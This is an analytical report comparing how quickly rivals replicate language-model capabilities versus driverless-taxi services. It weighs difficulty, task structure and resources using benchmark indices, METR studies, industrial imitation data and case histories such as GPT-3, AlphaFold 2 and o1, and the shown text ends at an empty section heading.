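# Does the Difficulty of a Task Predict How Long Rivals Take to Replicate It? Text Models and Physical Systems Compared

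## What is being asked, and how replication time is measured

When one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) achieves a new capability, others usually achieve it too, but how long they take varies a great deal. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are replicated quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Driverless taxis take much longer. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and few firms have anything comparable even now. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* listed Waymo as the only American company with a paid driverless taxi service of any scale, along with three in China: Baidu's Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony.ai.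 The Chinese carmaker Xpeng began carrying passengers with nobody in the front seat only in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026).

How hard a task is for people does not explain why driving systems take rivals longer to replicate than language models. Most adults learn to drive within months, but most would fail the science and mathematics tests on which rival language models catch up within a year. Either driving is harder in some other sense, or something other than difficulty causes the delay.

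### How a language model and a driverless car are made

A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training software feeds the network text from a very large collection, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with the one that follows, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Developers repeat this across the whole collection, which takes enormous computing power, and then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that developers increasingly look to this later training for improvement. The blogger edvintb, in *Model Maker Moats*, reduces the ingredients to algorithms, computing power and data, and points out that the original recipe was public. For GPT-3, which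 OpenAI published in 2020, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates a total computing bill of $49 million, including trial and error (90% range $15 million to $130 million), and a core team of 25 people.

A driverless car needs a longer chain of parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cameras that pick up signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar that measures the shape of the surroundings with lasers, and radar that tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses the sensor data into objects and their positions, while a slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third component predicts what other road users will do and plans a path, and a separate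 layer checks that path before the car follows it. Controllers then turn the path into steering and braking, using hardware that wears and breaks. The system also relies on detailed maps, a simulator, an automated critic that searches driving logs for mistakes, and people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026. A walking or grasping robot has much the same chain, with joints and hands in place of wheels.

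Language models and self-driving systems now use similar learning methods. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve have all moved to the transformer, the network design that language models use. It also describes how Waymo trains its driving network end to end, using errors in the final decision to adjust every earlier stage. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the publication that a single all-in-one network makes it "very easy to get started" but falls far short of full autonomy at scale. If he is right, a newcomer can replicate the early stages of a self-driving system about as easily as those of a chatbot, and the delay comes later.

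The more useful distinction is between clean and messy tasks, rather than between text and machines. A clean task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, has complete digital inputs, a clear measure of success, and trials that are easy to run and repeat. A messy task, such as a taxi ride across a city, has incomplete information, changing conditions, interacting parts, and mistakes that have serious consequences or cannot be undone. Plenty of text work is messy too. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the harm a failure can do slowed driverless cars, and that serious production software has the same problem because one error can expose millions of people's personal data. A single driving manoeuvre in a simulator, on the other hand, is fairly clean. Such cases help separate the effect of the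 medium from the effect of the task's structure.

### Three rival explanations

The difficulty hypothesis is that harder tasks take rivals longer to replicate. Testing it requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on replication time. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, with driving counted as hard because rivals took years to replicate it and its difficulty then used to explain the delay. Possible measures include the time a skilled person needs for the task, the share of existing systems that fail at it, and the amount the first developer spent. These measures can disagree widely. For example, driving across town takes a person little time, but the first developer spent a huge amount to automate it.

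Under the structure hypothesis, interacting parts and slow feedback delay replication, however difficult the task is. Parts interact when the best setting of one depends on the settings of others, so a rival who copies one part well may gain little. Feedback is slow when it takes a long time to find out whether a change works. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a related argument to Axios: unlike a chatbot user, who can reload after a bad answer, a car's passenger has to live with the consequences. As Axios notes, Waymo has an interest in this view, because strict standards of proof favour the company with the longest record. Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian firm Waabi are betting instead that learned systems can take a newcomer most of the way to a self-driving car.

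The resources hypothesis holds that replication time depends mainly on money, computing power and will, and little on the task itself. On this view, lags are long when few rivals have all three. GPT-3 offers some support. Rethink Priorities concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle for those who wanted a similar model, followed by expertise. Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind had both, and Rethink Priorities attributed their delay to a failure to grasp how useful such a model would be.

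These explanations overlap in most real cases, since hard tasks also tend to be expensive and messy. The informative cases are those where the explanations can be told apart, such as a very hard but clean task, a messy task that people find easy, or a rich and determined rival who still needs years. If "driving" means driving with a serious crash less often than a human, over millions of miles, in any weather, then difficulty includes reliability, and the difficulty hypothesis can explain almost any result. To avoid this, difficulty here means how hard it is to do the task once under given conditions, and the need to do it dependably counts as part of structure.

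### What counts as a match

Replication lag is the time from one developer's first achievement of a capability to a rival's equal achievement. Nearly everything turns on "equal".

Rethink Priorities uses the strictest definition of replication, in which a rival trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as the original and scores within 2% of it on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Meta replicated GPT-3 in this sense with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's publication. But DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after only seven months. It did this through what Rethink Priorities calls incremental research, which means changing the existing method somewhat and getting a result that is as good or better. The lag for GPT-3 is therefore seven or 23 months, depending on what counts, and the shorter figure is the relevant one for how long OpenAI's advantage lasted.

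A looser standard, and the usual one for language models, is an equal benchmark score. Meeting it amounts to a demonstration, meaning a capability shown under chosen conditions. Dependable service is a stricter standard, which requires delivering the capability to customers every day at a failure rate that they and regulators accept. Karpathy's account of self-driving to Patel shows how long dependable service can take to follow a demonstration. A Carnegie Mellon University vehicle drove itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 he rode in an early Waymo car that made no mistakes. He describes the remaining work as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. He disputed that self-driving "took a decade", because in his view it had not finished.

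Long development does not by itself mean a long lag, though. Suppose a leader needs one year for each nine, and a rival starts two years later and works at the same speed. The rival is two years behind at both the first nine and the sixth. If the rival instead needs eighteen months per nine, it is two and a half years behind at the first nine and five years behind at the sixth. The lag is longer for dependable service than for a demonstration only if something slows the rival relative to the leader. Waymo's long history is therefore not direct evidence that a rival must spend as long.

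Even the term "service" is imprecise. Jacobs reports in *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected* that in late 2025 Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides to selected users while it waited for permission to charge, and it is debatable whether that matched Waymo. There is also some room for dispute over how much help a "driverless" car may have, since a report from Senator Markey's office describes remote operators who give such cars approvals and clarifications in confusing situations.

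Replication time also depends on which rival is counted. The first rival's lag measures how long the leader was alone, while the typical rival's lag is a guide to how widely the capability spreads. The two differed sharply for GPT-3. Several well-funded companies had similar models within two years, but Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built one on its own. In driving, the senator's inquiry of February 2026 went to seven major American operators of autonomous vehicles. If Waymo was the only one of them with a paid taxi service at scale, as ChinaTalk reported, the typical American lag could not yet be measured.

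The last choice is whether to measure the gap backward or forward in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which can be computed from past scores alone. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it is always a forecast.

### Reading a gap from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring either gap requires a scale that covers both developers over several years. A single benchmark rarely works, because good models soon score near 100% and their scores no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. It is based on methods from educational testing,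 where examiners compare pupils who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' benchmark scores, using only models with enough informative results. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets them by fixing Anthropic's Claude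 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

On a chart with release dates along the bottom and ECI scores up the side, the vertical distance between the leader's line and the follower's is a gap in points, and the horizontal distance is a gap in months. Epoch AI measures the gap in months by looking backward. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the day's gap, and the published figure is the average over all days.

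The test of "not significantly better" is generous to the follower. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled data and treats the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under the stricter rule that the follower's central estimate must be higher, the four-month lag of early 2026 becomes six months. The vertical gap over the same period was 8 points.

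A single number also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own domain. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because no single ranking of difficulty can account for benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for models.

Comparing language models with physical systems is a bigger problem, because driverless cars don't take these tests and have no ECI score. The nearest public figures are miles and rides, and ChinaTalk cautions that companies report different levels of autonomy, mix supervised with driverless miles and disclose unevenly. In practice, people consider a language model replicated when a rival matches its scores, and a driverless car replicated when a rival runs a dependable service. Some of the gap between months for language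 models and years for driverless cars comes from this difference in standards, so a fair test has to compare demonstrations with demonstrations and services with services.

### One pair of curves, two gaps

Suppose a leader scores 150 points today and gains 1.5 points a month, while a follower scores 141 and gains 1 point a month.

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 141 | 135 |
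| Today | 150 | 141 |
| Nine months from now | 163.5 | 150 |

The leader passed 141 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower will reach 150 in nine months, so the forward-looking gap is nine months. Both are correct replication lags, the first a completed lag for capability level 141 and the second an unfinished lag for level 150. If both developers advance at constant speeds, the ratio of the forward-looking gap to the backward-looking gap equals the ratio of the leader's speed to the follower's, here 1.5 to 1. The gaps are then equal only when the speeds are equal, and the forward-looking gap is shorter when the follower is faster.

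Real trend lines can diverge this much or more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted lines to American and Chinese ECI scores and found a gap of about six months looking backward and eleven looking forward.

Straight lines leave out the possibility that a follower's speed depends on the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that covers a fixed amount of ground each month by its own research, a, and also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G by picking up the leader's knowledge. Its total speed is a + δG. While it keeps pace with the leader, its backward-looking gap is G / (a + δG). If the leader stops, G shrinks, there is less left to pick up, and the follower slows towards a. It draws level after ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a is the progress it picks up from the leader divided by its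 own progress at the moment the leader stops. The ratio of this catch-up time to the backward-looking gap is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which always exceeds 1. If u is about 3.9, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader and catching up takes twice as long as the backward-looking gap, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months. Gan took the six and the twelve from a scenario, so the four-fifths follows from assumed numbers and is not a measurement. Still, a short backward-looking gap may reflect a follower that relies largely on the leader's knowledge.

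### Four distortions

A lag counted from the leader's success does not show when the rival began. By scaling01's dates, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody builds a model that size in a week, so those intervals do not measure how long copying takes. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities estimates that without OpenAI's papers another developer would have arrived at such a model, or at the regularities behind it, in about six months (90% range, one to eighteen). The seven months from GPT-3 to Gopher therefore cannot all count as time spent following OpenAI. Where possible, one should record a rival's starting date next to its lag.

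Rivals who give up pose a different problem because they never produce a lag. Averaging only the rivals who succeed therefore makes replication look faster than it is, especially where failure is common. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company Cruise, and the volunteer collective EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Rethink Priorities wrote. If one of five rivals matches the leader after two years, another does so after four, one quits, and two are still trying after eight, the average among those who succeeded is three years. The median of all five, counting the quitter as never arriving, is more than eight years.

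Benchmarks can also mislead when developers tune their models to public tests. Moonshot's own table put Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 noticed that the list included no serious mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models generally do worse on private tests than on public ones, and concludes that its own figure may understate the true gap. A robot video filmed under favourable conditions presents the same risk, and usually comes with no score to check.

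Finally, leaders delay announcing their models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If that was the version announced, a lag measured from the announcement is at least six weeks too short. Followers also delay publication, which makes the measured lag too long. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI waited four months to publish GPT-3 and DeepMind waited nine to publish Gopher, so measuring from paper to paper overstates DeepMind's lag by about five months. The seven-month figure is too short because it runs from OpenAI's publication to the date DeepMind had a working model. Adding OpenAI's four-month delay brings it to eleven months.

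## Why a task can be hard for the first developer and easy for the second

Testing the difficulty hypothesis requires a definition of "difficult", and the word can mean at least four things. A task can be hard for people, hard for machines, resource-intensive to achieve the first time, or resource-intensive to achieve again. *The Universal Robot* (Hans Moravec, 1991) gives an example of a task that was hard for a person but easy for a machine. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, and a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

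A new drug can be easier to copy than to discover. The economist Edwin Mansfield notes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that without patents, an imitator could often work out a new drug's composition and start producing it quickly and fairly cheaply, even though its inventor may have spent a fortune finding it.

The replication lag depends most directly on the resources needed to repeat a task, so a non-circular test has to measure how well the other three predict the lag.

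### Hard for people, hard for machines

Moravec's paradox is the claim that the first two kinds of difficulty run in opposite directions. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In a 1991 essay, he described how groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but a machine for finding and moving the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

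Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both efficiently, and everyone does them so well that nobody notices the skill. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. He estimated that computers of 1991 were about a million times better than people at arithmetic, roughly level with them in narrow reasoning such as chess, and about a million times worse at perception and movement.

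The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He mainly objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and researchers ignore them because they offer no challenge. Others, such as predicting hit songs, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid them because nobody makes progress. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. In that sample, tasks that are hard for people will be easy for machines and vice versa, whether or not this pattern holds for tasks in general. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may draw on the older abilities of perception and common sense instead of being a separate skill.

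The selection argument seems right as an objection to a general law, but it doesn't refute the chess example. That one example is enough to show that human effort can be a misleading guide to how hard tasks are for machines when the tasks are of very different kinds. How hard a task is for machines also changes over time. Object recognition used to be a standard illustration of the paradox, but Narayanan points out that people stopped citing it after deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

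He suggests that a lack of ways to check answers may limit machine reasoning. A chess program gets immediate and accurate feedback on millions of games, while a program writing legal arguments does not. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a similar "verifier's rule" from the researcher Jason Wei, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify the result. If so, part of what people call machine difficulty comes from the task's structure, specifically how easily its results can be checked.

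### What METR found about messy tasks

Within a single field, human and machine difficulty agree much better than Moravec's paradox suggests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to language models. They work at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities. Their formula for a model's chance of success is

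probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference is that Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR assumes that whatever takes people longer is harder for models. On METR's tasks that assumption worked well: the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success.

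Human completion time predicted model success less well for individual tasks. One task was to find a fact in a folder of reports. When the researchers gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed by one letter from the report's actual name, and then guessed. Completion time also depends on who does the task. Adding simple comments to ten code files took the software's own maintainers less than five minutes and an outside contractor more than an hour and a half. Models failed all 30 attempts at this task.

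Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

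Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which is close to what this report means by structure. Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 features, each worth one point. These included a changing environment, mistakes that permanently lower the achievable score, uncertainty about which action caused which effect, a need for real-time coordination, and no way to check an answer along the way. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The team thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

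Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1% below what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. That may overstate its importance, because the team chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time. However, progress was just as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier group.

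Differences between fields were larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other fields and a different one to Tesla's self-driving software. Time horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming mostly ran from 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR warned that any single estimate is noisy, and models have since far exceeded the 2025 levels. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

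Newer tests show the same unevenness. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compared human and machine difficulty on long computer tasks. AI agents found 44.4% of tasks hard when a skilled user needed less than half an hour, 57.4% when the user needed 30 minutes to two hours, and 76.3% when the user needed more than two hours. This trend is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox would predict, but the short tasks that were hard for agents were hard mostly because of what the agents had to see and click. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

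These studies all measure performance, not replication. Messiness lengthens the replication lag only if it hurts the follower more than the leader, or if it slows everyone's progress enough that the same gap in capability takes longer to close.

METR's comparison across fields gives an idea of how large the second effect could be. A follower with half the leader's time horizon is one doubling behind. If horizons double every four months, as they did for METR's software tasks, the follower needs four months to reach the leader's present level. At Tesla's pace, it would need 20 months. Slower progress across a field can therefore make a lag five times as long, even when copying is equally easy in both fields. This estimate is rough because METR measured Tesla by a different method and followed only one company.

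### What the follower is spared

The first developer's effort can be divided into four parts. Discovery means finding a method that works, including the time lost on methods that fail. Inputs are the data, computing power, equipment and skilled staff. Building means training, assembling and adjusting the system. Validation means showing that the system works well enough for its purpose.

Discovery is the part a follower is most likely to skip, because a published paper, a former employee of the leader or even the finished product can show which method worked. The follower normally has to obtain its own inputs, though they may be cheaper by then. It also has to build its own system unless the leader has released the design or the trained model. Validation is the hardest part to reuse; for example, one company's safe miles on the road do little to show that another company's car is safe.

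Two hypothetical projects each took the first developer 46 months, with the parts of each done one after another. The first project was mostly a search for a method, and the second was mostly construction and testing. In each case, a rival starts the day the first developer finishes, works at the same speed, and saves 90% of the search time but no other time.

| | Discovery | Inputs | Building | Validation | Leader's total | Rival's lag |
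|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search project | 36 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 46 months | 13.6 months |
| Construction project | 6 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 46 months | 40.6 months |

The rival spends 3.6 months on discovery and 10 on the rest in the search project, compared with 0.6 and 40 in the construction project. The two projects were equally difficult in that they took the leader the same time, but the construction project takes the rival about three times as long to copy. A harder project can even be faster to copy than an easier one. A search project with 90 months of discovery and 10 of everything else would take the leader more than twice as long as the construction project, but a rival could copy it in 19 months.

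These results depend on the assumption that the rival saves 90% of the discovery time. If it saves only half, the lags become 28 and 43 months, and the ratio falls from about three to about one and a half. Followers in AI may save less than 90%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that learned a competitor's methods instantly would have to do a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes three months.

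The assumption about starting dates matters even more. Suppose the method leaks a year after the leader finds it, and the rival starts work at once. In the construction project, the leader finds the method in month 6, so the rival starts in month 18 and finishes in month 58.6, only 12.6 months behind the leader. In the search project, the leader finishes before the method leaks, so the rival starts from the finished product, as before, and its lag is still 13.6 months. The threefold difference disappears because the rival in the construction project does most of its building and testing while the leader is doing the same.

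When building and validation make up a large share of the work, rivals therefore lag far behind only if they start late or work more slowly than the leader. Several of Waymo's rivals in self-driving cars started years before it had a service to copy, so a late start cannot fully explain their delay. In other cases a late start may fully explain the delay, because starting early means committing years of work to a product that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

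### Knowing that it can be done

A demonstration changes a rival's decision about whether to attempt a task, even if the leader reveals nothing about the method. Say a laboratory thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working, the attempt would cost $50 million, and success would be worth $150 million. The expected return is $30 million, so the laboratory does not try. Then a competitor announces success, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 70%. The expected return is now $105 million, so the project is worth starting. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put far more effort into it.

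A few hints about the method also save a lot of searching. If there are ten plausible approaches and only one works, a laboratory trying them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. If the leader's announcement rules out all but two, the average falls to 1.5, which is 73% fewer attempts, even if no one publishes the full method.

However, a demonstration can prove something quite narrow. People already drive and fold laundry every day, so the open question was whether a machine could do these tasks with available sensors and software at an acceptable cost. A robot video gives only part of the answer, because it doesn't show whether a dependable service is possible.

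A rival can make a lot of progress from an announcement and a few hints, as happened with AlphaFold 2. This DeepMind system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, did extremely well at the CASP14 prediction contest in 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close within seven months with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2, which compared related protein sequences, used the attention mechanism familiar from language models, and produced the structure directly through a component that handles rotations in space correctly. The team did not know the detailed architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training minimises) or the training techniques, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold appeared.

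RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, its average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape fits the real one, was 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10^21 calculations, compared with 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2, so less computing may explain some of the gap. By this report's definition, the academics had not yet replicated AlphaFold 2, and seven months is the lag for reaching a somewhat lower level. That lag is also counted from DeepMind's success, so it excludes any earlier work by the academics.

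Even so, the case counts against the difficulty hypothesis. Predicting protein structures is extremely hard for people, and it had been hard for machines too. But it is also a clean task, with digital inputs and a laboratory-determined structure to score each prediction against, and a small team replicated most of the result in well under a year. Epoch AI's other example is reasoning models, which several laboratories released within months of OpenAI's o1.

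### How long industrial imitation took

There are only a handful of such cases in AI, and most come from clean tasks. Economists have studied a broader range of products. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study, which Mansfield later summarised, of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Thirty-four of the products already had an imitator, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation. The cost included everything from applied research to factories and the start of marketing. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to its product launch.

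On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, but both ratios varied widely. For about half of the products, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about half, the time ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. If an innovator needed 46 months, an imitator would need about 18 months at a time ratio of 0.40 and the full 46 at a ratio of 1.00. The two invented projects above have ratios of 0.30 and 0.88, so neither looks extreme compared with ordinary industry.

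For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitator's product was no better. In many of these cases the innovator had a technological lead, often because long experience with related products and processes had given it tacit knowledge that no patent disclosed. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11% at the median, though by about 30% for drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

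Imitation time in this study is the length of the imitator's own project. The replication lag runs from the innovator's launch, so it is a year shorter than the imitation time if the imitator starts a year before the launch, and a year longer if it starts a year after. Early starts were probably common, because information travelled quickly. In a survey of 100 American firms published in 1985, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and that details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

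If technical details spread in a year but imitation still takes 70% as long as innovation, lack of information cannot be the main obstacle for imitators. In terms of the four parts, if discovery was a third of the original work, a follower that saves 90% of discovery and nothing else will take 70% as long. The typical product in the study thus behaved more like the construction project than the search project. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found a related difference in citations, where the most common delay before one firm's science influenced another's was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology. However, citations show only that a firm knows about an idea, not that it can reproduce the result.

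The first developer's effort predicts the second's well when projects differ greatly in size, but poorly when they are similar. Imitation time is the innovator's time multiplied by the ratio of imitation time to innovation time, so it varies with both the innovator's time and the ratio. Suppose the middle half of the ratios runs from 0.40 to 1.00, a 2.5-fold range, and the ratio is unrelated to how long the innovator took. If the middle half of innovation times also spans a 2.5-fold range, the innovator's time would account for half of the variation in imitation time on a logarithmic scale. With a fourfold range it would account for about 70%, and with a 1.5-fold range for only 16%.

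If difficulty is measured by the first developer's total effort, the difficulty hypothesis correctly predicts that driverless taxis take longer to replicate than language models, because Waymo's project took far longer than GPT-3. But Waymo's total includes years of building and validation as well as discovery. Those years were needed because the taxis have to work dependably, a requirement this report counts as structure. A correlation between total effort and replication lag would therefore support both hypotheses equally.

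## How quickly rivals have matched language models

Language models are a cleaner test of the difficulty hypothesis than driverless taxis because the medium and the basic training method have stayed much the same since 2020, while the tasks have become far harder. In 2023 developers competed on school word problems and short programs, and by 2026 on long software projects and simulated attacks on company networks. If harder tasks take longer to replicate, the time rivals need to catch up should have grown over those years.

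### GPT-3: a short project after a long wait

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months, and Meta completed a deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23. Producing OPT-175B took only about 78 days of that time, compared with 92 days for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's core team had 11 people to OpenAI's 25, and that Meta spent $6 million on computing, including trial and error, to OpenAI's $49 million. By the measures used in Mansfield's industrial study, the replication took 0.85 times as long as the original project and cost 0.12 times as much, counting only computing. Industrial imitation usually costs far more relative to the original.

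Meta saved much of that money by starting later, when it could train on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI had used. By then, other developers had also released free software for spreading a huge model across thousands of chips. A rival in no hurry therefore has a reason to wait, and that wait lengthens the measured lag for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty.

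Apart from shortages of computing power and expertise, rivals faced few obstacles. Data was a minor expense, at roughly $660,000 for GPT-3's unprocessed text, and most of the necessary ideas were public. Money and skill could partly replace each other. Rethink Priorities estimates that on a computing budget of about $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. A rival with about $10 million could afford more failed runs and would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience.

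The largest laboratories mainly lacked conviction, so their lag depended on how soon they became convinced that very large language models were worth pursuing. DeepMind was already coming round to the idea when OpenAI published GPT-3. Google had paid less attention and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Rivals' lags were thus seven, 18 and 23 months, depending on who was trying and how much they wanted to succeed. The task was the same for everyone, so its difficulty cannot explain this spread, which fits the resources hypothesis.

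### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic matched it just under a year later with Claude 3 Opus, which came out at the end of February 2024 and scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with GPT-4's 126. Among open-weight models, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as having caught up after about 14 months. It scored 125, and the difference from GPT-4's score was not statistically significant.

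Rivals matched the next big advance much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. R1 scores about 139 on the ECI, compared with 135 for o1-preview and 141 for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Anthropic and xAI had reasoning models at about R1's level in February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them all in March with 144.

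Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4 and four to six months to match o1, although o1 was the more capable model. The difference may be due to what each advance required. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations, and DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of that. If o1 was mainly a new method applied to the kind of model rivals already had, it resembled the search project in the previous section.

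### The average lag since 2023

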